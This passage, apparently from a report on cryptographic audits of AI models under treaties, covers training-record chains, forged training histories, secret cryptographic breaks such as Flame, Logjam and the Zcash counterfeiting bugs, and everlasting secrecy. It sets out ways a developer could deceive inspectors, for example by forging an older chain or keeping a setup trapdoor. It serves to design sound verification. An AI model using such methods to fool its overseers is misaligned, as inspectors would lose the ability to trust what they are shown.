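*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system whose records raise the same problem, though it was designed to make machine-learning research more trustworthy, not for treaties. While a model trains, a program running alongside it records every update, with fingerprints of the model before and after and a hash of the data. The program also repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in the tests, to check that the trainer followed the declared procedure. The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took at most 19% longer.

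Each record contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. The program derives each key from the last with a one-way function, so someone who steals a key can't compute the earlier ones. Nobody can change or remove a record in the middle without breaking the chain. Any later verifier can check the whole chain, including whether it starts from the declared initial model and ends with the right checkpoint.

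Liu and Sharma assume that the hashes and signatures are secure and that the program signing the records is genuine. The first record names the run's first key and is signed with a permanent root key. A forger who could sign with the root key could choose a different first key and write a new chain. One forged signature might therefore be enough in the faster version of the system, which relies on disguising the program's code so that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That disguise may well fail before the signature scheme does. The date in the first record wouldn't help, since the forger could choose that too.

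A digest held by somebody else would solve this. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so a digest of the last record fixes the whole chain. If the inspector received that digest in 2027, a signature forged in 2036 couldn't change the history, as long as the hash function remained secure. Somebody would have to hash all the records again with a new function before the old one failed.

Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard partly provides such evidence, because trainers send it their records during training. After checking a run, it signs the result and stores it in a long-term database. Later readers can then rely on that result instead of checking the records again, but the signature will also need renewing. The random checks are meaningful only if a trainer can't keep restarting a run until they happen to miss its cheating, so in Liu and Sharma's security proof the verifier registers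 a single attempt for each run. Later readers may depend on the leaderboard for this too, because the finished chain doesn't show how many attempts failed.

A developer could use fine-tuning to give a model a false history. The system accepts any initial model the trainer supplies. The verifier can examine that model, but the new records don't show how it was made, so a reader in 2036 would have to look for an older chain that ends with the same model. If the old signatures could be forged by then, the developer could fabricate an older chain that ended with those weights and listed only permitted data, then fine-tune the model honestly. Both chains would pass every check. Putting a digest of the older chain in the first record of the new one would show only that the older chain existed in 2036, when it could already have been forged.

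## Breaks already in use when the proof was checked

A timestamp can show that a proof existed before anyone published a break, but the developer may have known about the break earlier. Premise S3 is about what the developer could do on the day of checking, and people who break a cryptographic scheme often have good reasons to keep quiet. The inspector usually learns only the date the break became public. The developer may also have been able to cheat without solving any hard problem, by keeping secret numbers from the proof system's setup or by spotting a mistake that everyone else had missed.

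### A secret attack on a hash function

In May 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. The discovery gave outsiders a rare chance to study a secret attack. Flame spread by posing as a Microsoft security update with a valid signature. Its makers had prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one harmless and one that let its owner sign software as Microsoft. A neglected part of Microsoft's licensing system signed the harmless certificate, and because the digests matched, the signature was also valid for the other one.

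CWI, the Dutch research institute where Marc Stevens worked, announced that the collision came from a technique unknown in published research. Flame's makers apparently used it in February 2010, more than two years before anyone else noticed. They may have begun developing it before June 2009, when Stevens and his colleagues released the code for their own attack. Stevens's tool for finding traces of a collision in a single file still detected this one, probably because the new technique built on the attack that Xiaoyun Wang's team had published.

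In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens (2015) reconstructed much of the attack's design from the one surviving certificate. They saw considerable expertise but no sign of techniques superior to the public ones, although the announcement had described the design as world-class cryptanalysis. They estimated that a collision took about 40,000 hours of processor time, or three days on about 560 processor cores, which even a university research group could have managed. The best published attack needed roughly 1/27 of that work.

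Academics had been publishing MD5 collisions since 2004, and Microsoft had told certificate authorities to stop using MD5 signatures by January 2009 but overlooked its own licensing service. Flame is therefore poor evidence that states can secretly break schemes that academics consider sound. It is better evidence of how long a forgery can go unnoticed, and a good reason to stop relying on a hash function as soon as the first collisions appear.

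### What to infer in 2030 about a proof from 2027

Suppose the soundness of the developer's 2027 proof depended on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and in 2030 somebody publishes a fast way to compute them. The inspector should ask whether the developer could have used that method in 2027. If it needs a large quantum computer, the developer is unlikely to have had one in secret three years before the first public machine, because building one takes years and involves many suppliers and staff. But if it runs on ordinary computers, a few mathematicians could have found it by 2027 and told nobody outside the company.

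Some made-up probabilities show how much difference this makes. Say that before seeing the proof, the inspector thought there was a 20% chance that the checkpoint broke the rule. A developer with a compliant checkpoint always passes. A developer with a non-compliant one passes only if it has a break, in which case it forges the proof. If *k* is the chance that the developer had a break in June 2027, then

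chance that the claim is false, given an accepted proof = 0.2k / (0.8 + 0.2k).

In 2027 the inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a fast algorithm for ordinary computers exists, and a 10% chance that the developer has found it if it does, so *k* is 0.1%. When somebody publishes such an algorithm in 2030, the 1% becomes 100% and *k* rises to 10%, although the inspector has learned nothing new about the developer. If somebody announces a quantum computer instead, *k* might rise only to 0.5%.

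| What the inspector knows in 2030 | Chance that the developer had a break in 2027 | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| No break is public | 0.1% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Somebody has built a new machine | 0.5% | About 1 in 800 |
| Somebody has published an algorithm that would have run in 2027 | 10% | About 1 in 41 |
| The developer definitely had a break | 100% | 1 in 5 |

In the last row, the inspector is no more or less confident in the developer's claim than before, because the developer could certainly have forged the proof.

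The formula assumes that having a break doesn't affect whether the developer follows the rule. That may be too optimistic, since a developer who knows it can't be caught has less reason to comply. If a developer with a break would ignore the rule half the time, the figure for the published algorithm rises from 2.4% to about 6%.

Collecting more proofs of the same kind doesn't help, because a developer with a break could have forged twenty proofs about the checkpoint as easily as one. Twenty acceptances therefore still leave a 2.4% chance that the claim is false. More rounds reduce only the chance of a lucky guess.

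Evidence about *k* is more useful. If the people who found the algorithm in 2030 relied on tools that nobody had in 2027, the developer probably didn't find it first. If three teams found it independently within a few months, using ideas that had been around for years, it probably wasn't very hard to find, and the inspector should worry more. Better still, the developer can prove the claim again with a system that the algorithm doesn't affect. This works if the original commitment is still binding. An honest hash commitment would be, but the algorithm would also have broken the binding of a Pedersen commitment.

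### Work done in advance

A break that takes months to run can still defeat a proof with a ten-minute deadline if most of the work can be done before the check begins. Adrian et al. demonstrated this in 2015 with the Logjam attack.

The target was Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which computers use to agree on a shared secret before they exchange encrypted data. It relies on discrete logarithms modulo a large prime being hard to compute. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the best algorithm for computing them has four stages, and that the first three depend only on the prime, not on the number whose logarithm the attacker wants. For one 512-bit prime, a size left over from American export restrictions of the 1990s, those three stages took a week. After that, any logarithm modulo the same prime took about a minute, so an attacker who could briefly stall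 the two computers could interfere with their connection while they were still setting it up.

Many servers shared the same primes. Of the popular websites that still accepted such short primes, 92% used one of two. The more common one had been built into the Apache web server since 2005, so by the time of the attack anyone had had ten years to prepare. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could make the same preparations for 1024-bit primes, which were then widely used. They found that leaked documents about the US National Security Agency were consistent with the agency having already done this.

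Pedersen commitments have the same weakness if their public numbers never change. To cheat, the developer needs the logarithm of *h*, and it can start looking for it on the day somebody publishes the numbers. It can cheat if

start + preparation + time for each logarithm ≤ deadline for its last answer,

where the start is the first day on which the developer has both the method and the numbers. Suppose preparation takes a week and each logarithm takes a minute. If the two sides publish the numbers on 1 June 2027, the developer is ready on 8 June, six days before the inspection. If the inspector instead announces new numbers at nine o'clock on 14 June and wants the last answer by five, the developer is almost a week too late.

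The inspector has to choose a new prime, not just a new *h*. If the prime stayed the same, the developer's preparation would still be valid, and a new *h* would delay the developer by only one minute. The inspector also has to set a deadline, because neither measure works alone. A developer who has prepared for an old prime can meet any reasonable deadline if that prime is reused. The deadline still has to leave an honest developer enough time to compute its proof.

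The inspector also has to guess how fast the preparation could go with more hardware. Sieving, which usually splits into the most independent pieces, can be spread over as many processors as the attacker can afford. The next stage, solving a very large system of equations, is harder to divide. A developer of large AI models has more processors than almost anyone, so a margin based on what academics can do in a week would be too small.

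New numbers also conflict with the most convenient way to audit a model, which is to commit to its weights once and reuse that commitment. In the example of the five audits, the developer reuses it for eight years. A new prime in 2035 protects the commitments made that day, but the commitment to the weights still depends on the prime from 2027, which the developer has had eight years to work on. A developer who publishes a non-interactive proof usually has no deadline at all. In these cases the numbers need to be large enough to withstand years of preparation.

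### Setups with a trapdoor

Many short proofs need a trusted setup, in which somebody computes the public numbers from secret ones and is then supposed to destroy the secrets. Anyone who keeps the secrets, or later computes them from the public numbers, has a trapdoor and can make false claims pass verification. For someone who kept them, the break date is the day of the setup, even if the underlying mathematics never fails.

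The usual remedy is to create the numbers jointly, in what cryptographers call a ceremony. *The infinite inflation glitch*, a post on a research forum, explains that each participant contributes some randomness, and nobody can recover the trapdoor as long as one participant is honest. This suits a treaty well, because an inspector that takes part and destroys its own contribution doesn't have to trust the developer or anybody else. A state that joins later has to assume that the original participants didn't all collude. In some systems, including Pinocchio and its successor Groth16, the public numbers work for only one program, so a new test would require a new ceremony.

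A trapdoor can leave the inspector with no protection against false proofs without endangering the developer's secrets. In 2018 Fuchsbauer showed that, under a plausible assumption, several of the most efficient systems keep their zero knowledge even when a malicious party chooses the public numbers, though some need small changes first. For one widely used version of Pinocchio, adding four elements to the public numbers was enough.

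### Two counterfeiting bugs in Zcash

Even a perfectly run setup ceremony doesn't help if the procedure it follows is wrong. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, with a zero-knowledge proof to show that the payment creates no new money. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, was preparing a talk when he noticed an error in the 2014 paper on which its proof system was based. Because of this error, some numbers that should have been kept secret were published during the ceremony. According to Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, anyone with these numbers and a valid proof of one claim could turn it into a proof of any other, without a trapdoor or a fast computer. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had already reported a similar error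 in this family of proof systems, and correcting it affected the performance figures in papers at six conferences.

Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that only four people knew about the bug at first. They quietly included a fix in a planned upgrade that October and told the public the following February. An outsider who dated the break from the announcement would have been wrong by at least eleven months, and in this case the people keeping the secret were trying to protect users. The company didn't believe that anyone had exploited the bug, because very few people understood the cryptography well enough and nobody had seen unusually large transfers, but it admitted that it couldn't be certain. The bug exposed no private data.

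On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found another flaw, this time in Orchard, the part of Zcash that then held most of its hidden coins. The proofs were supposed to check a multiplication, but a missing condition let false inputs through. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby wrote a working attack and produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022. Developers fixed it within days, but the currency lost more than half its value after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

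Wilcox and colleagues think earlier misuse is unlikely because many of the world's best cryptographers had examined the code without finding the flaw. That is fair evidence that *k* was small. They also point to the speed of the fix, but this matters only for the few days after Hornby's discovery, not the four years before it. The timing of the discovery is more reassuring. Hornby had been working on Zcash since April, and found the flaw one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, the model that helped him. An attacker in 2023 would not have had that model.

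They also concede that cryptography alone can't settle the question. Flame's makers left traces because a collision requires peculiar data, but a forged argument may look exactly like an honest one. For example, a developer who switches the value in a Pedersen commitment reveals the same numbers that an honest developer could have revealed after committing to the new value from the start. Permanent hiding protects an honest developer's secrets, but it also prevents the inspector from finding evidence of a forgery in the transcript.

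### Limiting the damage without finding the forgery

Zcash dealt with the uncertainty by counting coins instead of examining proofs. Its hidden coins are held in separate pools. Payments within a pool are private, but the amounts entering and leaving it are public. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*, a guide from one of the currency's development groups, explains that a pool can never release more coins than have entered it. On 28 July 2026 the developers opened a new pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. Even if somebody had forged a million coins in Orchard, no more than the legitimate amount could leave it.

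The turnstile counts coins but doesn't distinguish real ones from counterfeits, so the guide goes too far in saying that any counterfeits are left stranded while the real coins move across. Someone pointed out in reply to Wilcox and colleagues that a quick counterfeiter could move the fakes first, and the shortage would then fall on honest owners who moved later. Individual owners may therefore not be safe, even though the total supply is. On the day Ironwood opened, about 40,000 coins had moved and about 3.6 million remained in Orchard, so most owners were still exposed to that risk.

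People also wanted more confidence in the new proofs than they had in the old ones. In June, two consultants from the auditing firm zkSecurity (2026) spent a week checking the Orchard code, mainly for missing conditions. Ironwood's developers went further and used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. If the specification is right, this can rule out the kind of mistake Hornby found, but it can't change what anyone did in Orchard before the fix.

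An AI agreement could use a similar count. If inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and how long they ran, they can put an upper limit on undeclared training even if the developer forged every proof. They would have to collect these figures at the time, without relying on the same proof system.

After a bug in the proof system is fixed, the developer can prove an old claim about one checkpoint again, which Zcash's users couldn't easily do together for their old claims. The bug needn't affect the commitment. If the commitment is still binding and the developer still has the weights and the random numbers, a new proof can remove the doubt about the old one. This is a good reason to keep the original files long after the inspector has accepted the proof.

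### When the case for soundness weakens

Researchers sometimes find that the argument for a proof system's soundness was weaker than people thought, without showing that anyone could have cheated in practice. Two such results appeared in 2025.

The earlier break concerned the method of Fiat and Shamir, in which the prover computes its own challenges with a hash function. Security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. Researchers had long known of protocols for which the method is unsound with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol used in practice. Rothblum explains in *How to prove false statements* that for every choice of hash function, they can construct a program, a false statement about it, and a proof of that statement that the verifier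 accepts.

Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) quotes Eylon Yogev, who thought somebody could easily use the attack to steal money, and Ran Canetti, who suggested it might be time to "rethink and revise" other supposedly proven results. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) considered the situations still "highly contrived" but agreed that general security proofs for the method are now impossible. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since extended the work to claims written in R1CS, a common format for describing computations to a proof system.

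Whether there is reason to doubt a proof that people have already accepted depends largely on who chose the program, because the attack needs one built for the purpose. If the inspector wrote the test program and fixed it in advance, the result gives little reason to doubt the old verdict. If the developer supplied the program, the inspector should read it now, which is possible only if somebody kept it with the proof. An interactive proof in which the inspector chose the challenges at random isn't affected, because it doesn't use the method.

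The other result, from November 2025, was about proofs built mainly from hash functions, which many people favour because Shor's algorithm doesn't break them. The prover encodes its calculation as a long, redundant table, commits to the table with hashes, and opens the entries that the challenges select. How many entries it must open depends on how easily a bad table can pass for a good one. Many designers had relied on unproved conjectures about this, and several groups showed that the strongest of these conjectures were false.

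For a table four times as long as the data, the conjecture implied that each opened entry would cut a cheat's chance of success to about a quarter, so 64 entries would reduce it to 2⁻¹²⁸. Researchers can prove only a cut to about half per entry, or 2⁻⁶⁴ in total. A cheat can keep retrying a non-interactive proof in private, and a state may be able to make 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the refutations gave nobody a way to forge proofs with the parameters in use, and milder versions of the conjectures, which would reduce the claimed strength of existing proofs only slightly, may still be true. So the inspector has much less reason to revise *k* than after a published break. A designer who had required 128 entries from the start would have no reason to revise it, because the provable bound would already give about 2⁻¹²⁸.

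### A true claim or a remarkable algorithm

Brassard and colleagues imagined a sceptic who had to consider only one alternative to a genuine proof, a breakthrough in factoring. In a real system, the sceptic would also have to consider that someone kept a trapdoor from the setup or that the code has an unnoticed bug. The inspector can reduce both risks by taking part in the setup and having the code formally verified. An algorithmic breakthrough is harder to rule out, and it is less far-fetched when the prover is an AI developer, now that a model has found a serious weakness in a candidate signature standard in 60 hours.

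Such a developer would normally want to announce an algorithm like that if it were looking for customers, since few results would be better publicity, but it might be told to keep the algorithm secret if it worked closely with its government. That relationship may matter as much as the mathematics when the inspector estimates *k*.

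## When secrecy called permanent still fails

Masked commitments reveal nothing about a secret, whatever anybody invents later, but other parts of an audit can. The two sides also exchange data, use keys, publish results and run other protocols at the same time, and any of these can put the secret on record. Premise H2, that the transcript determines the secret, can therefore hold even when every commitment hides perfectly. Some designers accept this and count on H1 failing instead, because they expect that nobody will have kept the messages.

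### Limited during the protocol, unlimited afterwards

Müller-Quade and Unruh's 2007 paper *Long-term Security and Universal Composability* formally defines everlasting security, under the name long-term security. The definition compares two runs of the same task. In the real run of the checkpoint audit, the developer and the inspector exchange the protocol's messages. In the ideal run, a trusted go-between takes the weights and the prompts, computes the score and tells the inspector only that, while a simulator makes up messages to match those of the real run. During either run, everyone, including the attacker and the simulator, has only feasible computing power. Afterwards, a machine with unlimited computing power receives the attacker's complete record and guesses which run it came from. The protocol is secure if the machine does at most negligibly better than chance.

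A record that passes this test contains almost no information about the weights beyond the score, because the simulator in the ideal run never had them. No later invention can extract more, because the definition already covers every possible way of processing the record.

The definition lies strictly between the two older kinds of security:

| Security | Attacker's computing power during the protocol | Attacker's computing power afterwards |
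|---|---|---|
| Computational | Limited | Limited |
| Everlasting | Limited | Unlimited |
| Unconditional | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A masked commitment on its own belongs in the middle row. It isn't unconditionally secure, because a prover with unlimited computing power could open it either way. But as Unruh pointed out in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* in 2013, breaking its binding after the protocol has ended achieves nothing, because by then the recipient "is not listening any more".

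### Two secure parts and an insecure whole

Unruh's main example of how this can go wrong is oblivious transfer. One party holds two messages and the other chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't find out which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. An inspector could use it to read one of two training logs without revealing which part of the training it suspects. Portmann and Renner (2021) explain in *Security in quantum cryptography* that two parties who have oblivious transfer can also jointly compute any practical function of their private data.

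Claude Crépeau and Joe Kilian proposed in 1988 to build oblivious transfer from commitments and qubits. As in certified deletion, a qubit can carry a bit in either of two ways, and reading it in the wrong way gives a random result. A standard version works like this:

1. The developer writes random bits into a row of qubits, choosing one of the two ways at random for each, and sends them.
2. The inspector reads each qubit in a way that it picks at random, and commits to its choices and its results.
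3. The developer names some of the qubits, and the inspector opens its commitments for those. Wherever the inspector read a qubit in the way the developer wrote it, the bits must match.
4. The developer announces how it wrote the remaining qubits. The inspector now knows which ones it read correctly, about half of them.
5. The inspector sorts the remaining qubits into a correctly read group and a wrongly read group, and lists the correct group first if it wants the first log, or second if it wants the second. The developer masks each log with the bits of the corresponding group, so the inspector can unmask only one.

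Without the commitments, the inspector could store the qubits until step 4, read all of them correctly and unmask both logs. If the commitments are ideal, the protocol is secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

Unruh shows that masked commitments do not give everlasting oblivious transfer, even though they hide the inspector's choices permanently and need to stop the inspector from changing them only while the protocol is running. No other choice of commitment would work either. Everlasting security has to withstand an attacker who follows every rule during the protocol, which takes no unusual computing power, and computes without limit afterward. Hoi-Kwong Lo had already proved that unconditionally secure oblivious transfer is impossible, and Lo's proof is easy to adapt to attackers who follow the rules.

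If the two sides exchange only ordinary digital messages, at least one of them can't keep its secret from an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the developer can never tell from the transcript which log the inspector chose, then an inspector who chose the other log could have produced the same transcript. After the protocol, an inspector with unlimited computing power can search for random numbers that fit the transcript and the other choice, repeat the final calculation with them and obtain the second log. If no such random numbers exist, a developer with unlimited computing power can work out the inspector's choice from the transcript.

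With qubits, the protocol fails at step 2. The inspector can read a qubit with a reversible operation, without looking at the result, and commit to that unknown result. Portmann and Renner describe this trick for a related kind of commitment. If the developer asks for an opening, the inspector looks at the result and opens the commitment correctly. If the developer doesn't ask, the inspector can undo the reading and recover the original qubit. With a masked commitment, it can't do this until it has enough computing power to break the binding, so it has to store the qubits until then. It then undoes its wrong readings, reads those qubits correctly and unmasks the second log. Perfect hiding makes this possible, because sending a commitment that contains no trace of the result doesn't disturb the qubit.

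An anonymous reviewer suggested to Unruh that this trick was the whole problem. Unruh agrees that it explains the quantum case, but notes that standard commitments also fail when all messages are classical, so combining protocols must be at least part of the problem.

One remedy is a signature card, a tamper-proof chip that signs messages for its owner without revealing the signing key, even to the owner. The card can sign only a definite message, so the committer has to look at the result. With such cards and quantum communication, Unruh obtains everlasting security for any joint computation. Signature cards without quantum communication can't provide everlasting oblivious transfer, and neither can quantum communication with only a public list of keys or a shared random string.

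### Which proofs are affected

Oblivious transfer is impossible because both sides have secrets that must last. Many other joint computations have the same problem. If the inspector wanted to keep its test prompts secret from the developer permanently, and the developer wanted to keep its weights secret from the inspector in the same way, one of the two secrets would generally have to depend on a computational assumption continuing to hold.

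In a plain zero-knowledge argument, only the prover has a lasting secret, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. For example, the round-trip protocol with masked commitments hides the prover's secret permanently when the two sides run it in isolation.

Everlasting secrecy is more complicated when a protocol runs alongside others. Müller-Quade and Unruh defined a version of it that holds however protocols are combined, and found that the usual kinds of setup aren't enough to achieve it. One is a common reference string, a random string that everybody trusts and that exists before the protocol starts. Another is a public directory of keys in which each public key determines its secret key. They proved that with either setup, commitments that meet their definition are impossible, and so are zero-knowledge arguments for claims of any real difficulty.

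This result removes a guarantee about combined protocols, but it doesn't show that any transcript leaks. In a typical security proof, the simulator plants a trapdoor in the reference string. Much like the two settings of the switchable public numbers described earlier, a string with a trapdoor and an honest one can look the same to any feasible computer but different to an unlimited one. The unlimited machine in the definition could then tell the ideal run from the real one. The developer's real audit has no simulator, and if its string is honest, the commitments still hide perfectly.

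Unruh draws the same distinction. In oblivious transfer, the unlimited attacker can work out one party's secret input, but in other cases a "break" may mean only that no simulator exists. Missing simulators are also a familiar problem outside everlasting security. Jost and Maurer, in *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees*, note that commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can be secure on their own and still fail the security definitions for combined protocols, because no efficient simulator can exist without setup.

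Berger, Broadnax and colleagues (2023) found a way around the result for commitments in *Composable Long-Term Security with Rewinding*. Their security proof recovers a committed value by rewinding the attacker to an earlier point and running it again, so it needs no planted trapdoor for that step. The resulting everlasting commitments stay secure when combined with other protocols and need only a reference string. The same paper uses them to build zero-knowledge arguments with the same properties. Oblivious transfer remains impossible even in this framework.

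Similarly, somebody could refute an assumption behind encrypted commitments and still learn little about the committed data. Suppose a new method can guess each committed bit correctly 51% of the time. Cryptographers would rightly call the hiding broken. But if the data is a model's billion 16-bit weights, which take up 2 gigabytes, the guesses would provide at most about 0.6 megabytes of information, and the reader would still be far from having a working model. The developer should still worry, because it can't take back the transcript and somebody may improve the method.

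### Leaks around a perfectly hiding proof

The most obvious leak is an ordinary encrypted link. Suppose the developer proves its score with masked commitments, but also sends the checkpoint to an isolated cluster over the internet, encrypted with a key from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Anyone who recorded the connection and later breaks the key exchange can read the weights, even though the proof itself is perfectly secret. Sending only the encrypted openings of the commitments has the same weakness, because a masked commitment together with its encrypted opening is no safer than the encryption.

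A one-time pad would avoid this. The pad is a random key as long as the message, which the two sides use once and then destroy. Getting the pad to both sides is difficult. Unruh remarks that people who meet in person to share a short key could just as well exchange enough key material for one-time pads, because storage is cheap. A 2-gigabyte checkpoint needs a 2-gigabyte pad, which a courier could carry on a memory stick.

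Müller-Quade and Unruh point out that an RSA or ElGamal public key determines the matching secret key, so after a break anyone can compute the secret key, which exposes every message encrypted to the public key. Breaking a signature key is less serious, since it lets people forge new signatures but doesn't decrypt anything. Quantum key distribution, in which two parties send qubits to agree on a secret key, relies on this difference when the parties use ordinary signatures to authenticate their messages. An attacker must forge a signature during the exchange, because breaking the signature scheme later doesn't reveal the agreed key.

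A signature can leak the signed statement. Suppose the developer signs a secret statement that a training run took a certain number of chip-hours, and the inspector sees only the signature. The inspector can try one number after another until the signature verifies, without breaking any cryptography. The developer should sign a masked commitment to the statement instead.

Sometimes the claim reveals the secret. If the developer publicly claims to know the prime factors of a number, anyone who learns to factor quickly can compute them from the number without the proof. Zero knowledge means only that the proof reveals nothing beyond what the claim already determines. A claim about a checkpoint is safe in this respect if it refers to the weights only through a masked commitment.

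The result itself can also reveal secrets. In an election where everybody votes for the same candidate, the published total shows how each person voted, however good the cryptography. An audit score between 0 and 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, so five such audits reveal less than 50 bits about a model with 16 billion bits of weights. But if the secret is whether the model can help with one particular weapon, a single yes-or-no result may reveal all of it.

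Finally, a commitment hides perfectly only if its random number is truly random. Most programs expand a short random seed into as many random-looking numbers as they need. Suppose the developer makes a separate Pedersen commitment to each 16-bit weight, using 256-bit random numbers that all come from one 256-bit seed. For any candidate seed, a reader with unlimited computing power can calculate the value each commitment would have to hold. A wrong seed gives an effectively random 256-bit number, which has only a 2⁻²⁴⁰ chance of being small enough to be a weight. Checking one commitment therefore leaves about 2¹⁶ wrong seeds, and checking a second almost certainly leaves only the right seed, which reveals every weight.

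No real computer could try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so the danger in practice is a flaw in the generator. If a generator chose its seed from only about four billion possibilities, an ordinary computer could recover the weights within days. It wouldn't need to calculate any difficult discrete logarithms, because it could compare each result with a table of the 65,536 possible weights. To avoid relying on a generator, a developer would need 32 gigabytes of physical randomness for a billion commitments. Müller-Quade and Unruh give a similar warning about trusted devices that compute random-looking answers from a secret seed, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could break the function after the protocol ends.

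### Votes that should stay secret

Electronic voting has tested premise H1 more thoroughly than any other application. To let voters check the count, many systems publish every encrypted vote on a public web page, where anyone can save a copy. A future government could decrypt the votes and punish people for them. A coercer can also threaten voters today by saying he will check in ten years how they voted.

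In 2006 Tal Moran and Moni Naor designed a voting system with what they called everlasting privacy. The voter enters a vote on a machine in a polling booth, and the machine publishes a Pedersen commitment to it. After the polls close, the system publishes the votes in random order with a zero-knowledge proof that they match the commitments. In *Security Models For Everlasting Privacy*, Grontas, Pagourtzis and Zacharakis (2020) credit Moran and Naor with the idea that privacy in voting should last for ever, but integrity matters only "until the loser is convinced".

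Internet voting is harder because somebody else has to count the votes that people cast at home. One version of Helios, an online system that the University of Louvain has used to elect its president, replaces the published encrypted votes with Pedersen commitments. But the authorities need the openings to count the votes, so each voter also sends them in encrypted form over a private link. Although the commitments are perfectly hiding, anyone who records those encrypted openings and later breaks the encryption can read the votes.

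In 2013 Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues, in *Practical everlasting privacy*, proposed a definition under which this system is nevertheless secure. The test is whether an attacker could notice if the votes of two honest voters were swapped. Today's attacker can watch all the public channels but can't break the cryptography. The future attacker has enough computing power to break it but sees only what the system published on its web page, because recording every voter's connection at the time would have taken a lot of effort.

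Researchers adapted two automatic proof tools to check several voting systems. Helios fails if it publishes encrypted votes next to the voters' names, because the future attacker can decrypt them. It passes if it leaves out the names. The version with Pedersen commitments also passes, as does a simplified model of Moran and Naor's system.

The result for the Pedersen version depends entirely on the missing records. An attacker who had saved the private messages could decrypt the openings and read every vote. Arapinis and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on which channels somebody records, and argue that including all of them usually makes it too strict to be practical. Grontas and colleagues are less willing to assume this after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. They distinguish three levels of everlasting privacy:

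- **Weak:** the future attacker has only the public record.
- **Ordinary:** it also has everything that an attacker who took part in the election learned at the time.
- **Strong:** it also has recorded communications and data from insiders.

They conclude that perfectly hiding commitments reach at most the weak level if the openings travel over private channels. Anonymous channels might reach the strong level, since a decrypted vote does less harm if nobody can link it to a voter, but they ask whether this just replaces one problem with another.

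Most designers have settled for the weaker protection. In *SoK*, Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023) examined 25 voting protocols that aim for everlasting privacy and found that most consider only outsiders who can't monitor the whole network. One older approach also protects votes from some of the people who count them, but only for simple ballots. For ballots on which voters rank candidates, all the promising protocols require voters to trust either all the election authorities or all the vote counters. Haines and colleagues list this as an open problem.

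### An inspector who keeps every message

An attacker with limited records is a poor model of an inspector, who already has a copy of every message. The inspector's government may also be recording the developer's other connections. Müller-Quade and Unruh cite the VENONA project, in which American and British agencies stored encrypted Soviet messages for years until they could read some of them.

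The developer should therefore treat everything it sends the inspector as if it were public. It needs what Grontas and colleagues call strong everlasting privacy, at least against the inspector's own records and any links that the inspector's government can tap.

The developer has an advantage over a voter, who has to let somebody else count the vote and so must let information about it leave their computer. The developer can calculate the score itself, prove that it is correct and keep the openings private. If the proof is a perfect zero-knowledge argument and the other possible leaks are closed, the inspector can keep the messages for a century and still learn nothing more about the weights.

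This advantage disappears when somebody else's computer has to handle the weights. An isolated cluster that repeats parts of a training run needs the actual files. If the developer sends them over an ordinary encrypted link, their lasting secrecy depends on nobody having recorded the traffic. The developer can avoid that risk by delivering the files on physical drives, since there is then no encrypted traffic to record.

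### Communication that outlives its encryption

If physical delivery is impractical, the developer could try to keep an eavesdropper's recording incomplete. An early approach relied on the eavesdropper's limited memory. Somebody broadcasts more random data than anyone can store, and two parties use a short shared key to select the same few bits from it. Even if the key leaks later, the eavesdropper no longer has the data. But this can also fail when combined with other protocols. Müller-Quade and Unruh describe such a scheme that is secure with an ideal short key, but insecure if the two parties obtain the key from an ordinary key exchange.

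In 2025 Dodis, Guan and colleagues, in *HELP*, developed a method that relies on servers deleting their data. In the basic version, from earlier work by Dodis and Yeo, a server holds a long random string:

1. The sender picks a random seed and sends it to the server, which uses it to extract a one-time pad from the string.
2. The sender masks the message with the pad, and sends the masked message and the seed to the receiver using ordinary encryption.
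3. The receiver sends the seed to the server, gets the same pad and removes the mask.
4. The server erases the string.

Suppose the receiver collects the pad within a day and the server then erases its string. An eavesdropper who breaks the encryption ten years later obtains the masked message and the seed, but the seed is useless without the string. The encryption therefore has to last only until the server erases the string. Unlike the earlier scheme, this one is proven to work with any encrypted channel that is secure when combined with other protocols.

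The basic version assumes that the eavesdropper can't see what the server sends its users. Using several servers weakens that assumption but can't remove it. Dodis and colleagues explain that if an attacker can always observe the links to all the servers, everlasting privacy is impossible without keys shared in advance. One honest server is enough if the others are only careless or curious, but if some may actively cheat, most of the servers must be honest. These conditions are reasonable for a company hiding from criminals, but a developer hiding from a rival state would have to consider how many of the servers that state could tap or infiltrate.

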